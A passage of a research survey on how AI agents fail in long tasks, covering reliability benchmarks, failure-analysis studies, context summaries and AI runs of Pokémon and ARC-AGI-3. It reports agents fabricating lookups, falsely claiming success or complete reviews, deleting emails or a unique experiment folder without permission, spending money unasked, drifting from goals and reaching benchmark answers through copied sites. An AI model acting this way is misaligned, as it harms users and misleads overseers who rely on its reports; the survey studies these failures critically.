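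Calibration improved most. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but stagnated or fell on GAIA. The most accurate of the 15 agents scored 0.54 on discrimination overall, barely better than guessing. Such an agent's confidence may correctly reflect that it fails one task in five, but it gives a company little help in deciding which results to check.

Consistency between runs remained low, even though the researchers reduced randomness in the models' choice of words by setting their temperature to zero where they could. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. This can matter even when the result is correct. If an agent sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock, an interruption between the two steps can leave the customer paying for something the shop doesn't have.

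Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest one reason could be that larger models know more ways to solve a task. But an agent that fails every time also counts as consistent, which may be why the least accurate agent, with 17% accuracy, had the fifth-best score for repeating its outcomes.

After publishing their first version, the researchers corrected the consistency formula. The original formula gave a task no credit unless all five runs agreed. A task with four successes in five runs now scores 0.36 instead of 0. They also closed loopholes that let agents reach GAIA's answers, for example by browsing to a website that hosted a copy. Their conclusion stayed the same. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

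The study covers only two benchmarks, one of which has 26 tasks, and uses a single harness for each. A better harness might check the agent's work or retry failed steps, so the results may not apply to products such as Claude Code and Codex.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would also be reliable, because it would succeed every time, but they point out that none of the agents they tested was close to perfect. They also argue that how reliable an agent should be depends on how much a person checks its work. Coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the output, but an agent that acts alone has no one to catch its mistakes. In one case they cite, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it spent $31.43 on an order without asking for his approval.

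### Does a good score on short tasks predict success on long ones?

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) varies task length systematically, which τ-bench and the Princeton study do not. Its 396 tasks fall into four groups, based on the authors' estimate of how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. Each group contains equal numbers of software, web research and document tasks. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

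In the simpler harness, the average success rate on a single attempt fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. The drop varied widely by type of work. On a score that gives credit for partly finished work, software tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while document processing hardly changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes require four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length require 15 to 25.

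Khanal and colleagues report that capability and reliability rankings differ substantially. They define capability as success on the shortest tasks and reliability as success on the longest. Both are pass@1 scores, so the comparison shows whether short tests predict performance on long tasks, but not whether an agent succeeds every time.

| Model | Shortest tasks | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 66.7% |
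| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 54.5% |

The clearest example is Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B, which scored almost the same on short tasks but 20 points apart on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air fell from first on short tasks to fourth on long ones, but its short-task lead was well within the margin of error. The same four models were the top four in both rankings and the same two came last, so "diverge substantially" is too strong a description of the difference. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order.

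#### Why did added memory hurt?

The second harness gave the agent a notepad where it could save a note at any step, and included all its notes in every later prompt. None of the ten models did better with it on the two longer groups of tasks, even though longer tasks give an agent more to remember. Khanal and colleagues class the effect as harmful for six models and neutral for four. The largest losses on the partial-credit score were 0.14 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.13 for Mistral Small 3.2. Two of the six lost only 0.03, the same as DeepSeek V3, one of the four classed as neutral.

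They attribute the result to notes using up steps and the growing list taking up space in the prompt. The harness limited the number of steps and the total amount of text, so notes left less room for the work. It also sent the conversation history back to the model, which made many notes redundant. The result is good evidence against adding this kind of notepad by default, but it doesn't show that memory is useless in runs too long for the history to fit in the prompt.

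#### Did the best models "melt down" more often?

Khanal and colleagues also report that two of the best models had the most "meltdowns", in which an agent's behaviour becomes incoherent. On the longest tasks, meltdowns occurred in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's. The researchers attribute this to the models' more ambitious strategies.

A simpler explanation for the higher meltdown rates may be that better models used more of their tools. The researchers detect meltdowns by measuring how varied an agent's last five tool calls are, and their threshold works out to at least four different tools in five calls. An agent that searches the web, opens a page, writes a file and runs it would cross that threshold while working sensibly, but one that repeats the same useless call would not.

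#### Do the results apply to the strongest models?

Khanal and colleagues tested no proprietary models and expect the leading ones to be more reliable. Those models will probably also succeed less often on longer tasks, since METR finds the same pattern, but the drop may be a different size. Success fell by 11 to 14 points between the shortest and longest tasks for the three best open models, compared with an average of 24 points for all ten models tested.

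The task lengths in *Beyond pass@1* are not comparable with METR's either. DeepSeek V3 completed 80% of the tasks rated at two hours or more, whereas METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, at about 1 hour 10 minutes. The paper's tasks are therefore probably much easier than METR's tasks of the same nominal length. The memory result is even harder to generalize, because one of the three best models showed no loss and another showed the largest loss of any model tested.

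### Consistency in the models of late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tests newer models, but on questions rather than agent runs. It put 544 simple questions to 18 models, which had no tools and answered each time in a single reply. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the main score is the chance that a model answers all four correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

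The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter score. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these scores are lower than they would be on everyday questions.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best, scoring 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on 16 tries in a row. If its errors had been spread randomly across questions, the second figure would have been about 70%, but Astra mostly failed the same questions every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-try score came from questions that a model always failed, and about half from questions it sometimes got right.

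About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. The same problems may affect agents that work from screenshots, though the test doesn't measure that.

Here, consistent success improved about as fast as accuracy. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the error rate on single tries fell from 14.3% to 6.6%, and the chance of at least one error in 16 tries fell from 50.3% to 26.3%. This doesn't contradict the Princeton study, because pass^k (the chance that all k tries succeed) rises whenever a model makes fewer errors, while the Princeton consistency score measures whether repeated runs agree, even if they all fail. A customer would notice the improvement in pass^k, but even with Fable 5.2, a company that needed 16 correct answers in a row to questions like these would fail to get them about a quarter of the time.

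## Where in a long run do agents go wrong?

During 2026, several research groups went through failed runs step by step to find out what went wrong, which a success rate doesn't show.

### Mistakes enter early and surface late

Wang and colleagues, who examined the "Alex Turner" run, also studied 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer research questions. For each run, the language model Claude read the whole log and filled in a 38-field form, recording the earliest mistake that led to the failure, the step where the failure became visible, and any evidence between the two that contradicted the mistake.

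In the Who&When runs, the original mistake came a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of two-thirds of a run later. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the original mistakes were wrong decisions by agents that had the information they needed. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting the result of a lookup that never took place.

In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

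In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the error returned in another form. Wang and colleagues judge that restoring the agent's earlier saved state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

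These figures depend on how a language model, Claude, read the logs, and no person has systematically checked its readings. Who&When includes human labels for the decisive mistake in each run, and Claude's choice was within one step of the human one in 59% of cases. Claude's choice was earlier in 37 of 88 runs, partly because it marked the first mistake in the chain, while the human annotators marked the step whose correction would have saved the run. Many of the runs were also short. One system supplied 59 of the 95 runs, and their median length was nine steps, so 18% of the way through a run of that length is about the second step.

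Sampling only failed runs has another weakness, because successful runs might contain just as many mistakes. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on command-line tasks, using seven models, mostly from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each failed run and settled its final labels. The decisive error typically came at step 7 of a 27-step failed run, which supports the finding that mistakes enter early.

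But 71% of the successful runs had also recovered from at least one error. Error messages and other signs of trouble appeared about equally often in successes (74%) and failures (72%). The agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successes but 37% of the failures.

The method exaggerates that last difference. In failed runs, it counted only responses that came before the point of no return, typically around step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. Successful runs had no such cut-off.

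*Capable but Unreliable* (Wilson Lee, 2026) seems to contradict the evidence that failures start early. It compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, measuring how closely each run's tool calls matched those common to successful runs. The two groups did not differ measurably until the second half of the run. Both results can be true, because an agent with a false belief may use the same tools as one without it for a long time. Some failures also have no single turning point. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people marked the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs, but about 43% of the failures had built up gradually.

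### What happens when the same task gets longer

Long tasks usually differ from short ones in more than length. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of length with HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks while keeping their type the same. It covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms.

HORIZON can lengthen a task by inserting necessary steps, such as an extra permission check before the agent changes a file. It can also combine several tasks into one, so that an agent on a shopping site must summarise the reviews of a brush and then find the totals of two orders. GPT-5-mini had always solved the original website and operating-system tasks, so a failure on the longer version was unlikely to mean that the original task was impossible.

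As tasks got longer, success rates held up for a while and then dropped sharply, at a different point in each domain. Web agents failed when tasks were made only slightly longer, while operating-system and database agents coped with larger increases. On robot-arm tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 96% of the time at the shortest length, then 26%, 11% and 4% as the tasks grew.

We can learn little about agents from the robot results, however, because the model wrote its whole plan before the simulator executed it and never saw whether a grasp had worked. Unsurprisingly, 95% of the failures in that domain were planning errors. Planning errors were also the most common kind elsewhere, at 79% for databases, 75% for websites and 37% for operating systems. Other failures on operating systems came from misunderstanding instructions (26%), failing to cope with the environment (17%) and running out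 of memory for earlier information (15%).

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. Their figures don't establish this, because they break failures down by domain and model, not by task length. Memory failures made up 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2% of Claude's.

The paper describes accumulated earlier errors as typical of long tasks, but that label applied to only 0.1% of operating-system failures and to none elsewhere. By contrast, the study of 95 failures found that agents kept and reused an error in 74 of them. The two studies probably use their labels differently, so comparing such percentages across papers is risky.

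### A false belief carried forward

In one run that Zhao, Li and colleagues describe, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page in the wrong folder because it never checked where it was. The mistake came to light at step 23, when the agent tried to save its changes and got an error because the folder was not a repository.

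Acting on an unverified assumption like this was the most common cause of failure in the sample, at 31%. More broadly, 58% of the decisive errors involved information the agent had but ignored, forgot or misread, while 33% came from a lack of knowledge or skill.

Notes can make a false belief last longer. Some systems in Who&When keep a shared plan and a sheet of known facts that agents consult as they work. When Claude placed the original mistake earlier than the human annotators had, it was usually because the plan or sheet already contained a wrong assumption, and the annotators had marked a later step that relied on it.

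Late steps contain so many errors partly because earlier mistakes cause later ones. Rahman and colleagues had a language model sort mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. New mistakes made up 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run, but only 39% in the last third.

### Instructions lost in a summary

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to review an email inbox and suggest messages to delete, but told it not to act until the user gave permission. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary and prompted the agent to continue. The agent never deleted an email before the summary in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

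The agent, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was not a leading model, but newer models also lose instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on rebuilding a program from scratch. The task came with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, and the tenth about two.

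The scores of the two models with the largest context windows barely changed, no matter how often the harness summarised the conversation. These models could reread their progress in files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. A benchmark that scores the finished program can therefore miss the loss of those rules. In real users' sessions with coding agents, summaries dropped instructions on how to work about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

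An agent can also disregard an instruction that is still in its context. In an example from HORIZON, an agent on a shopping site filters for new products but, many pages later, adds a refurbished one to the cart.

### Drift and loops

An agent drifts when it gradually stops pursuing the goal it was given. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found some tendency to drift in every agent it tested, especially when the agent's surroundings put pressure on it to abandon the original goal. Newer agents drift less. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models managing an imaginary hedge fund kept to the goal of maximising profit under similar pressure. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. A company that replaces the model in the middle of a long job may therefore also have to correct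 the history the new model inherits.

An error that looks like drift can have another cause. In one HORIZON run, an agent added up a list of numbers, then counted the files in an unrelated system folder and gave that count as its answer. Runs on other tasks ended with nearly the same command, so the test setup may have caused the error.

Loops are easier to recognise. Another HORIZON agent tried to open a shop's home page and got an error page. It correctly described the error, then tried the same address twice more.

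In the command-line study, agents mainly repeated one approach after the point of no return in 15% of failed runs. They wasted more steps repairing the wrong problem, which was the main activity in 24% of failed runs and accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. A simple rule against repeated commands would not catch this, because each repair is different.

### Declaring success without checking

Many failed runs end with the agent reporting that it has finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested agents on tasks in simulated personal apps. Among the agents that announce when they are done, 76% of failures ended in a false claim of success. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89% across the tests, so the rate of false claims is not a fixed property of language models.

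In late 2026, agents were still claiming success on tasks they had failed. In *RUIBench* (November 2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex controlled robots. Claude Code claimed success in 82% of its failed attempts and Codex in 71%. The agents made most of these false claims without checking the scene again, and they had often already received pictures that showed the failure. A separate model given only the final pictures identified 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's.

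Agents can claim to have finished a task when they have done little of it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on reviewing collections of files. In 53% of the runs where an agent had not read every file, it still claimed a complete review. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the files made this claim about as often as those that had read nearly all of them.

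Near misses are less common. In 124 runs on the long command-line tasks of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), agents chose to stop before their time ran out. Only 14 of these runs had earned at least three-quarters of the available score and fallen just short of passing.

An agent can pass a benchmark task and still do damage along the way. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find. That folder held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark scored the run as solved.

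### Failures that come from the harness

Some runs fail because of the software around the model. In Who&When, 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs several others. In 26 of these (45%), the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator by rejecting one of its requests. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

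Wang and colleagues found this with a text search of the logs, so it doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. The people who labelled the runs blamed another agent in 21 of the 25 cases, most often the one that browses the web. A developer who relied on those labels would have tried to improve the browsing agent, when the fix was to make the harness report the rejected request and stop.

Other studies leave such runs out. Zhao, Li and colleagues planned 5,040 runs, but 1,197 crashed or never finished, mainly because of the harness or the computers running it. They excluded these runs because they were studying the agents' behaviour. Their failure percentages therefore cover only completed runs, while a customer would also face the crashed and unfinished ones.

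Most failures can't be divided so cleanly. The email agent chose to delete messages, but only after the harness had replaced the conversation with a model-written summary. Changing the harness raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on the command-line tasks from 19% to 40%. But the most common decisive error in all 21 combinations of model and harness was misusing available information, so a better harness reduced failures without changing their main cause.

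### Which remedies have measured benefits?

Wang and colleagues also estimated which safeguards could have caught the 95 failures. An independent judge could have caught 74% of them, acceptance criteria fixed in advance 67%, and checking beliefs against the environment 43%. Nobody ran the agents again with the safeguards in place, so these figures are judgements from reading the logs, whereas the experiments below measured an effect.

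| Remedy | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained checker picks the best of several runs (Rahman and colleagues) | Command-line tasks solved | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| The same checker | Software repairs solved | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| A separate list of the user's constraints (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) | Constraints kept after a summary | 17% | over 90% |
| Repeating the constraint after the summary (same study) | Sessions with unauthorised deletions | 30% | 13% |
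| Giving a monitor the task's requirements (Zhao, Li and colleagues) | Doomed runs detected | 18% | 29% |
| Telling the agent which actions failed (*RUIBench*) | Failed attempts that end in a claim of success | 87.5% | 81.2% |

The checker in the first two rows is Scout, a small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on runs with human-marked mistakes. The larger gain was seven or eight of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and it came on the kind of work that made up most of Scout's training. Much larger models without that training were less useful than Scout as checkers. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised success on the command-line tasks to 84.3%, while Gemini 3 Flash lowered it slightly. The six leading models that Rahman and colleagues tested each found the first mistake in at most a third of long runs.

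Picking the best run also requires several complete attempts, which rules out jobs such as customer service. Lee's method uses less computation because it restarts only the third of runs that have strayed furthest by the halfway point. It raised their success rate by 8.8 percentage points, but restarting a run would not recall any emails it had already sent.

The evidence for fixing acceptance criteria in advance is indirect. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) notes that none of the harnesses it compared showed the agent the standard its work had to meet, so each agent had to invent its own test. In three failures, the agent noticed the discrepancy that the grader later marked as wrong, but attributed it to something other than its own work and stopped. In the monitoring experiment, the requirements helped most with runs that had ignored one of them, raising detection from 3% to 22%. Even so,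 the monitor usually detected a failure only after it was too late to fix.

Feedback from the environment helps if the agent can use it. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents working on software solved 72% of tasks after a first mistake, compared with 19% for agents doing other command-line work. They attribute the gap to the failing tests and error messages that software produces, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and they call the comparison preliminary. In *RUIBench*, automatically retrying failed actions reduced false claims of success further, to 75%, but didn't help the robots complete more tasks; a robot can carry out every action correctly and still leave the cup in the wrong place.

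Progress notes have the weakest support of these remedies. Salle and colleagues saved the full conversation to a file before each summary, so that the agent could look up anything it had lost. This didn't improve results for any model, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24, though with only two runs per task. Khanal and colleagues' notepad didn't help on longer tasks either. In both experiments the agent could already find most of what it needed elsewhere. The list of constraints worked much better, probably because it preserved instructions that existed nowhere else. None of these experiments tested notes passed from one session to the next, which an agent needs when a job lasts for weeks.

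## What happened when agents played video games for weeks?

Some of the longest agent runs that outsiders could watch were games of Pokémon. Each lasted days or weeks, so the agent filled its context window many times and had to rely on summaries and its own notes.

### Why a children's game became a test

*Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue* are nearly identical role-playing games from 1996. The player explores a fictional country, catches and trains creatures, and wins badges from eight gym leaders before a final series of battles. *FireRed*, a 2004 remake of *Red*, takes a person about 25 hours to finish, according to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (Hu, 2026).

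The game requires thousands of decisions, and many depend on earlier ones. For example, a key found on one floor of a building opens doors on the others. Viewers can follow progress by counting badges. Fast reflexes don't matter, because battles are turn-based and the early streams froze the game while the model computed its next move.

### The runs, from February 2025 to July 2026

David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, launched the stream Claude Plays Pokémon in February 2025. Before then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three badges in about 35,000 actions, whereas an older model never left the starting location. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI has been continously playing Pokémon Red for over a month* reported that the public run was unfinished after more than a month. That run also ended with three badges, but after more than 200,000 actions.

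Joel Zhang, an engineer unaffiliated with Google, built a similar stream for Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Blue* in May 2025, though The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* noted that it had considerable technical support. OpenAI's GPT-5 later finished *Red* in about a third of the steps o3 had needed, according to TweakTown's *ChatGPT-5 just beat Pokémon Red in record time for an AI*.

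Claude took another year to beat Pokémon. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a LessWrong post edited by Julian Bradshaw, covers three versions of Claude Opus up to the first victory.

| Date | Model | Game | Length of run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | over 200,000 actions | 3 of 8 badges |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | about 106,500 actions, 816 hours | Finished |
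| 2025, second run | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | 36,801 actions, 406 hours | Finished |
| 2025 | o3 | Red | 18,184 steps | Finished |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Red | 6,470 steps | Finished |
| By early 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | about 424 hours | Finished |
| By early 2026 | GPT-5.1 | Crystal | 108 hours | Finished |
| Until February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | about 200,000 steps | Reached Victory Road, the last cave |
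| From February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | 30,000 steps, then months in one cave | Reached Victory Road |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | – | Finished |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | – | Finished |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | FireRed | – | Finished |

### What each harness supplied

The harnesses in 2025 gave the models much more than the picture a human player sees. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compared the three streams as they were in mid-2025. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

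| Harness | Information besides the screenshot | Help with movement | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025 | Location, walkable squares, state of the team | Path-finder | Summaries in files, knowledge base |
| GPT, 2025 | Location, state of the team, money, colours of map squares | Small map that the model built itself | List of goals, notepad |
| Gemini, 2025 | Positions of objects, type of each square, where the player can walk | Path-finding agent, tools and code that the model wrote | Notepad, markers on a map, text description of the map |
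| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | None | None | Not published |

Gemini also had helper agents. The stream's page, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), describes a second copy of the model that reviewed the last 100 actions every 25 turns and suggested what to do next. Its advice came from what Gemini had learned about the game in training, and was often wrong. Other copies worked on routes and boulder puzzles. Claude's harness also included a critic until Hershey removed it. Karten and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that none of these streams had a way to review the agent's decisions.

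According to *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up*, many followers considered Claude's stream the best test of a model's own ability because its harness gave less help than the others. But all the harnesses kept changing. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* points out that Zhang adjusted Gemini's harness during its first run. For Opus 4.7, Hershey added tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots.

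### Why the runs can't be ranked

GPT-5's 6,470 steps can't be compared directly with Gemini's 36,801 actions, because the projects have no shared definition of a step, an action or a turn. One step may contain a single button press or a long sequence of them. Opus 4.7 could press more buttons per turn than earlier versions of Claude, and one viewer suspected that it pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, even though its step count was lower.

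Hours are no better as a measure, because they depend on how fast the model runs. Even Gemini's two runs don't show how much the model improved, because Zhang changed both the model and the harness between them.

Gemini later finished *Blue* with a harness comparable to Claude's, about two months before Opus 4.7 finished *Red*. This harness had no ready-made map and no agents for path-finding or boulder puzzles, but Gemini could still write programs to find its way.

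### Several models in one harness

Karten and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running five models in the same harness on the opening of *Pokémon Emerald*, up to the first gym leader. This time the game kept running while each model generated its next action.

| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner in the study | 18 min |
| Average human player | 1 h 22 min |
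| Gemini 3 Flash, average | about 2 h 24 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, fastest to slowest run | 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min |

GPT-5.2 came between the Gemini models and Claude. The times depend on how quickly a model replies as well as how good its decisions are. Gemini 3 Flash finished sooner than Gemini 3 Pro but needed more actions. In a contest on the same route, the entry with the fewest steps, 649, came fifth by time.

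The contest's winner took 40 minutes, about half as long as an average human player. It used a language model to break up the task and write scripts, then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks with reinforcement learning. Leading models without a harness made almost no progress. Claude Code, Codex and Google's equivalent also struggled, often because they tracked their progress in the game incorrectly. A harness that works well for programming may therefore work poorly for a long game.

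*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on *Pokémon Blue* up to the first badge, again using the same harness for every model. It measured game time in frames, which I have converted at 60 frames per second.

| Player | Frames | Game time |
|---|---|---|
| Human world record | about 40,435 | 11 min |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 44 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 1 h 19 min |
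| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 2 h 13 min |
| Kimi K3 | – | Did not reach the badge |

In *Emerald*, the average person took about four and a half times as long as the speedrunner. If the ratio is similar in *Blue*, Opus 5 played at about the pace of an average person. Fujinuma and colleagues also gave models the recording of Opus 5's run and 200 rounds to edit it into a faster one. The edited runs still took nearly four times as long as the record, barely improving on the original.

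### Weeks in one building

Opus 4.5 reached Silph Co., an office building with many floors, after 29,000 steps, then spent just over 50,000 steps inside. To get through, the player needs the Card Key, which looks like a small ball on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building.

Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless and usually failed to notice them. The harness put a small text label on such objects to show that they were a character or an item. The model rarely noticed the key, and when it did, it often mistook it for an unimportant character and walked on. It also couldn't keep track of so many floors in its notes, so it searched the same ones repeatedly for weeks. Then, on one visit, it picked up the key for no apparent reason.

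The next long delay, in the Cinnabar Mansion, lasted 112,000 steps. Switches in the mansion open and close barriers, and Opus 4.5 couldn't work out how they were connected. It kept writing wrong conclusions in its notes, which made the puzzle harder.

A single wrong note can end a run. In one of Hu's early tests, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" and acted on that note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu had to abandon the run. Hu then added an instruction to treat notes as guesses. Losing a correct note can also hurt a run. Opus 4.6 once recorded what the switches in Victory Road looked like, but later deleted the note while tidying its files.

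Karten and colleagues saw Claude models follow false information for long periods, Gemini models switch back and forth between conflicting goals, and GPT models stick to poor plans for hours or days. Google also reported that Gemini made worse decisions when its Pokémon team was close to defeat, behavior that PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* describes as panicking.

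### What the newer models overcame

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, compared with about 200,000 for Opus 4.5. It then spent months on puzzles that require pushing boulders onto floor switches. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* attributes this to poor vision. A viewer who commented on the post disagreed, blaming the model's reasoning and memory as much as its vision. Opus 4.6 had sometimes described the switch's odd-looking square and even suggested that it might be a switch, but it usually dismissed the square as decoration and went back to pushing boulders at random.

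Opus 4.7 could see the switches without the new zoom tool. It also avoided opposing trainers, which earlier versions couldn't do, and dropped failing approaches sooner. Giving up sooner sometimes wasted time, because the model left caves it could have finished. It still mistook a door for a conveyor belt, and took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing one boulder to the left.

It was also lucky that none of its Pokémon knew Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave and resets the puzzles. Earlier versions of Claude had often lost their progress by using Dig when they were stuck.

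According to the post, Opus 4.7 was not a big leap over Opus 4.6. A small improvement was enough because Opus 4.6 could already handle nearly everything except one type of puzzle, which had blocked the rest of the game.

A month later, Anthropic made the more striking claim that Fable 5 had finished *FireRed* using only raw screenshots. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also finished the game with a vision-only harness. Anthropic did not publish its harness, the number of steps or the cost, so Hu built a similar harness and tested the first part of the game. The harness gave the model one screenshot per turn, its own notes and a summary of the history every 20 turns. Fable 5 won the first badge in 1,785 turns for $65.40, but it still took detours and tested walls it should have remembered.

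### Did the models already know the game?

Hu instructed Fable 5 not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. Yet 141 turns before the game first mentioned "Oak's Parcel", the model wrote in its notes that it had to collect the item. It also predicted which creature its rival would choose. Fable 5 was reading the screen, but it already knew much of the plot and the route.

Hu then ran the same model and harness on *Pokémon Crystal*, where Fable 5 failed to get past the first route in 763 turns. Its notes included a general idea of where to go, but much less detail than its notes for *FireRed*. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single session with several restarts, which ended when Hu's credit ran out. Still, it suggests that the model's success on *FireRed* came partly from knowledge of a famous game.

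#### A test with unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a benchmark designed to rule out such knowledge. The foundation's staff invented new turn-based puzzle games, played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Most of the games used for scoring are private.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a typical person who completes a level takes *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the agent scores

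(*h* / *a*)²

for that level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore scores 25%. The test stops an agent that takes more than five times as many, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero.

Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 and the last 5/15. An agent that matches the person on the first four levels but fails the fifth scores 10/15, or 67%. Finishing a level in fewer actions than the person earns a small bonus, but no game can score above 100%.

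At least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, which is what the foundation means when it says that people can solve all the games. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Opus 4.7, which finished *Pokémon Red* in May, scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. At that point, an agent could finish a famous game and still do very poorly in an unfamiliar one. The following scores, from ARC Prize's *Results* and the original paper, show how quickly that changed.

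| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The harness accounts for part of the rise. ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with summaries, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair because they were available to all users and not designed specifically for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

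One harness made for particular games raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another.

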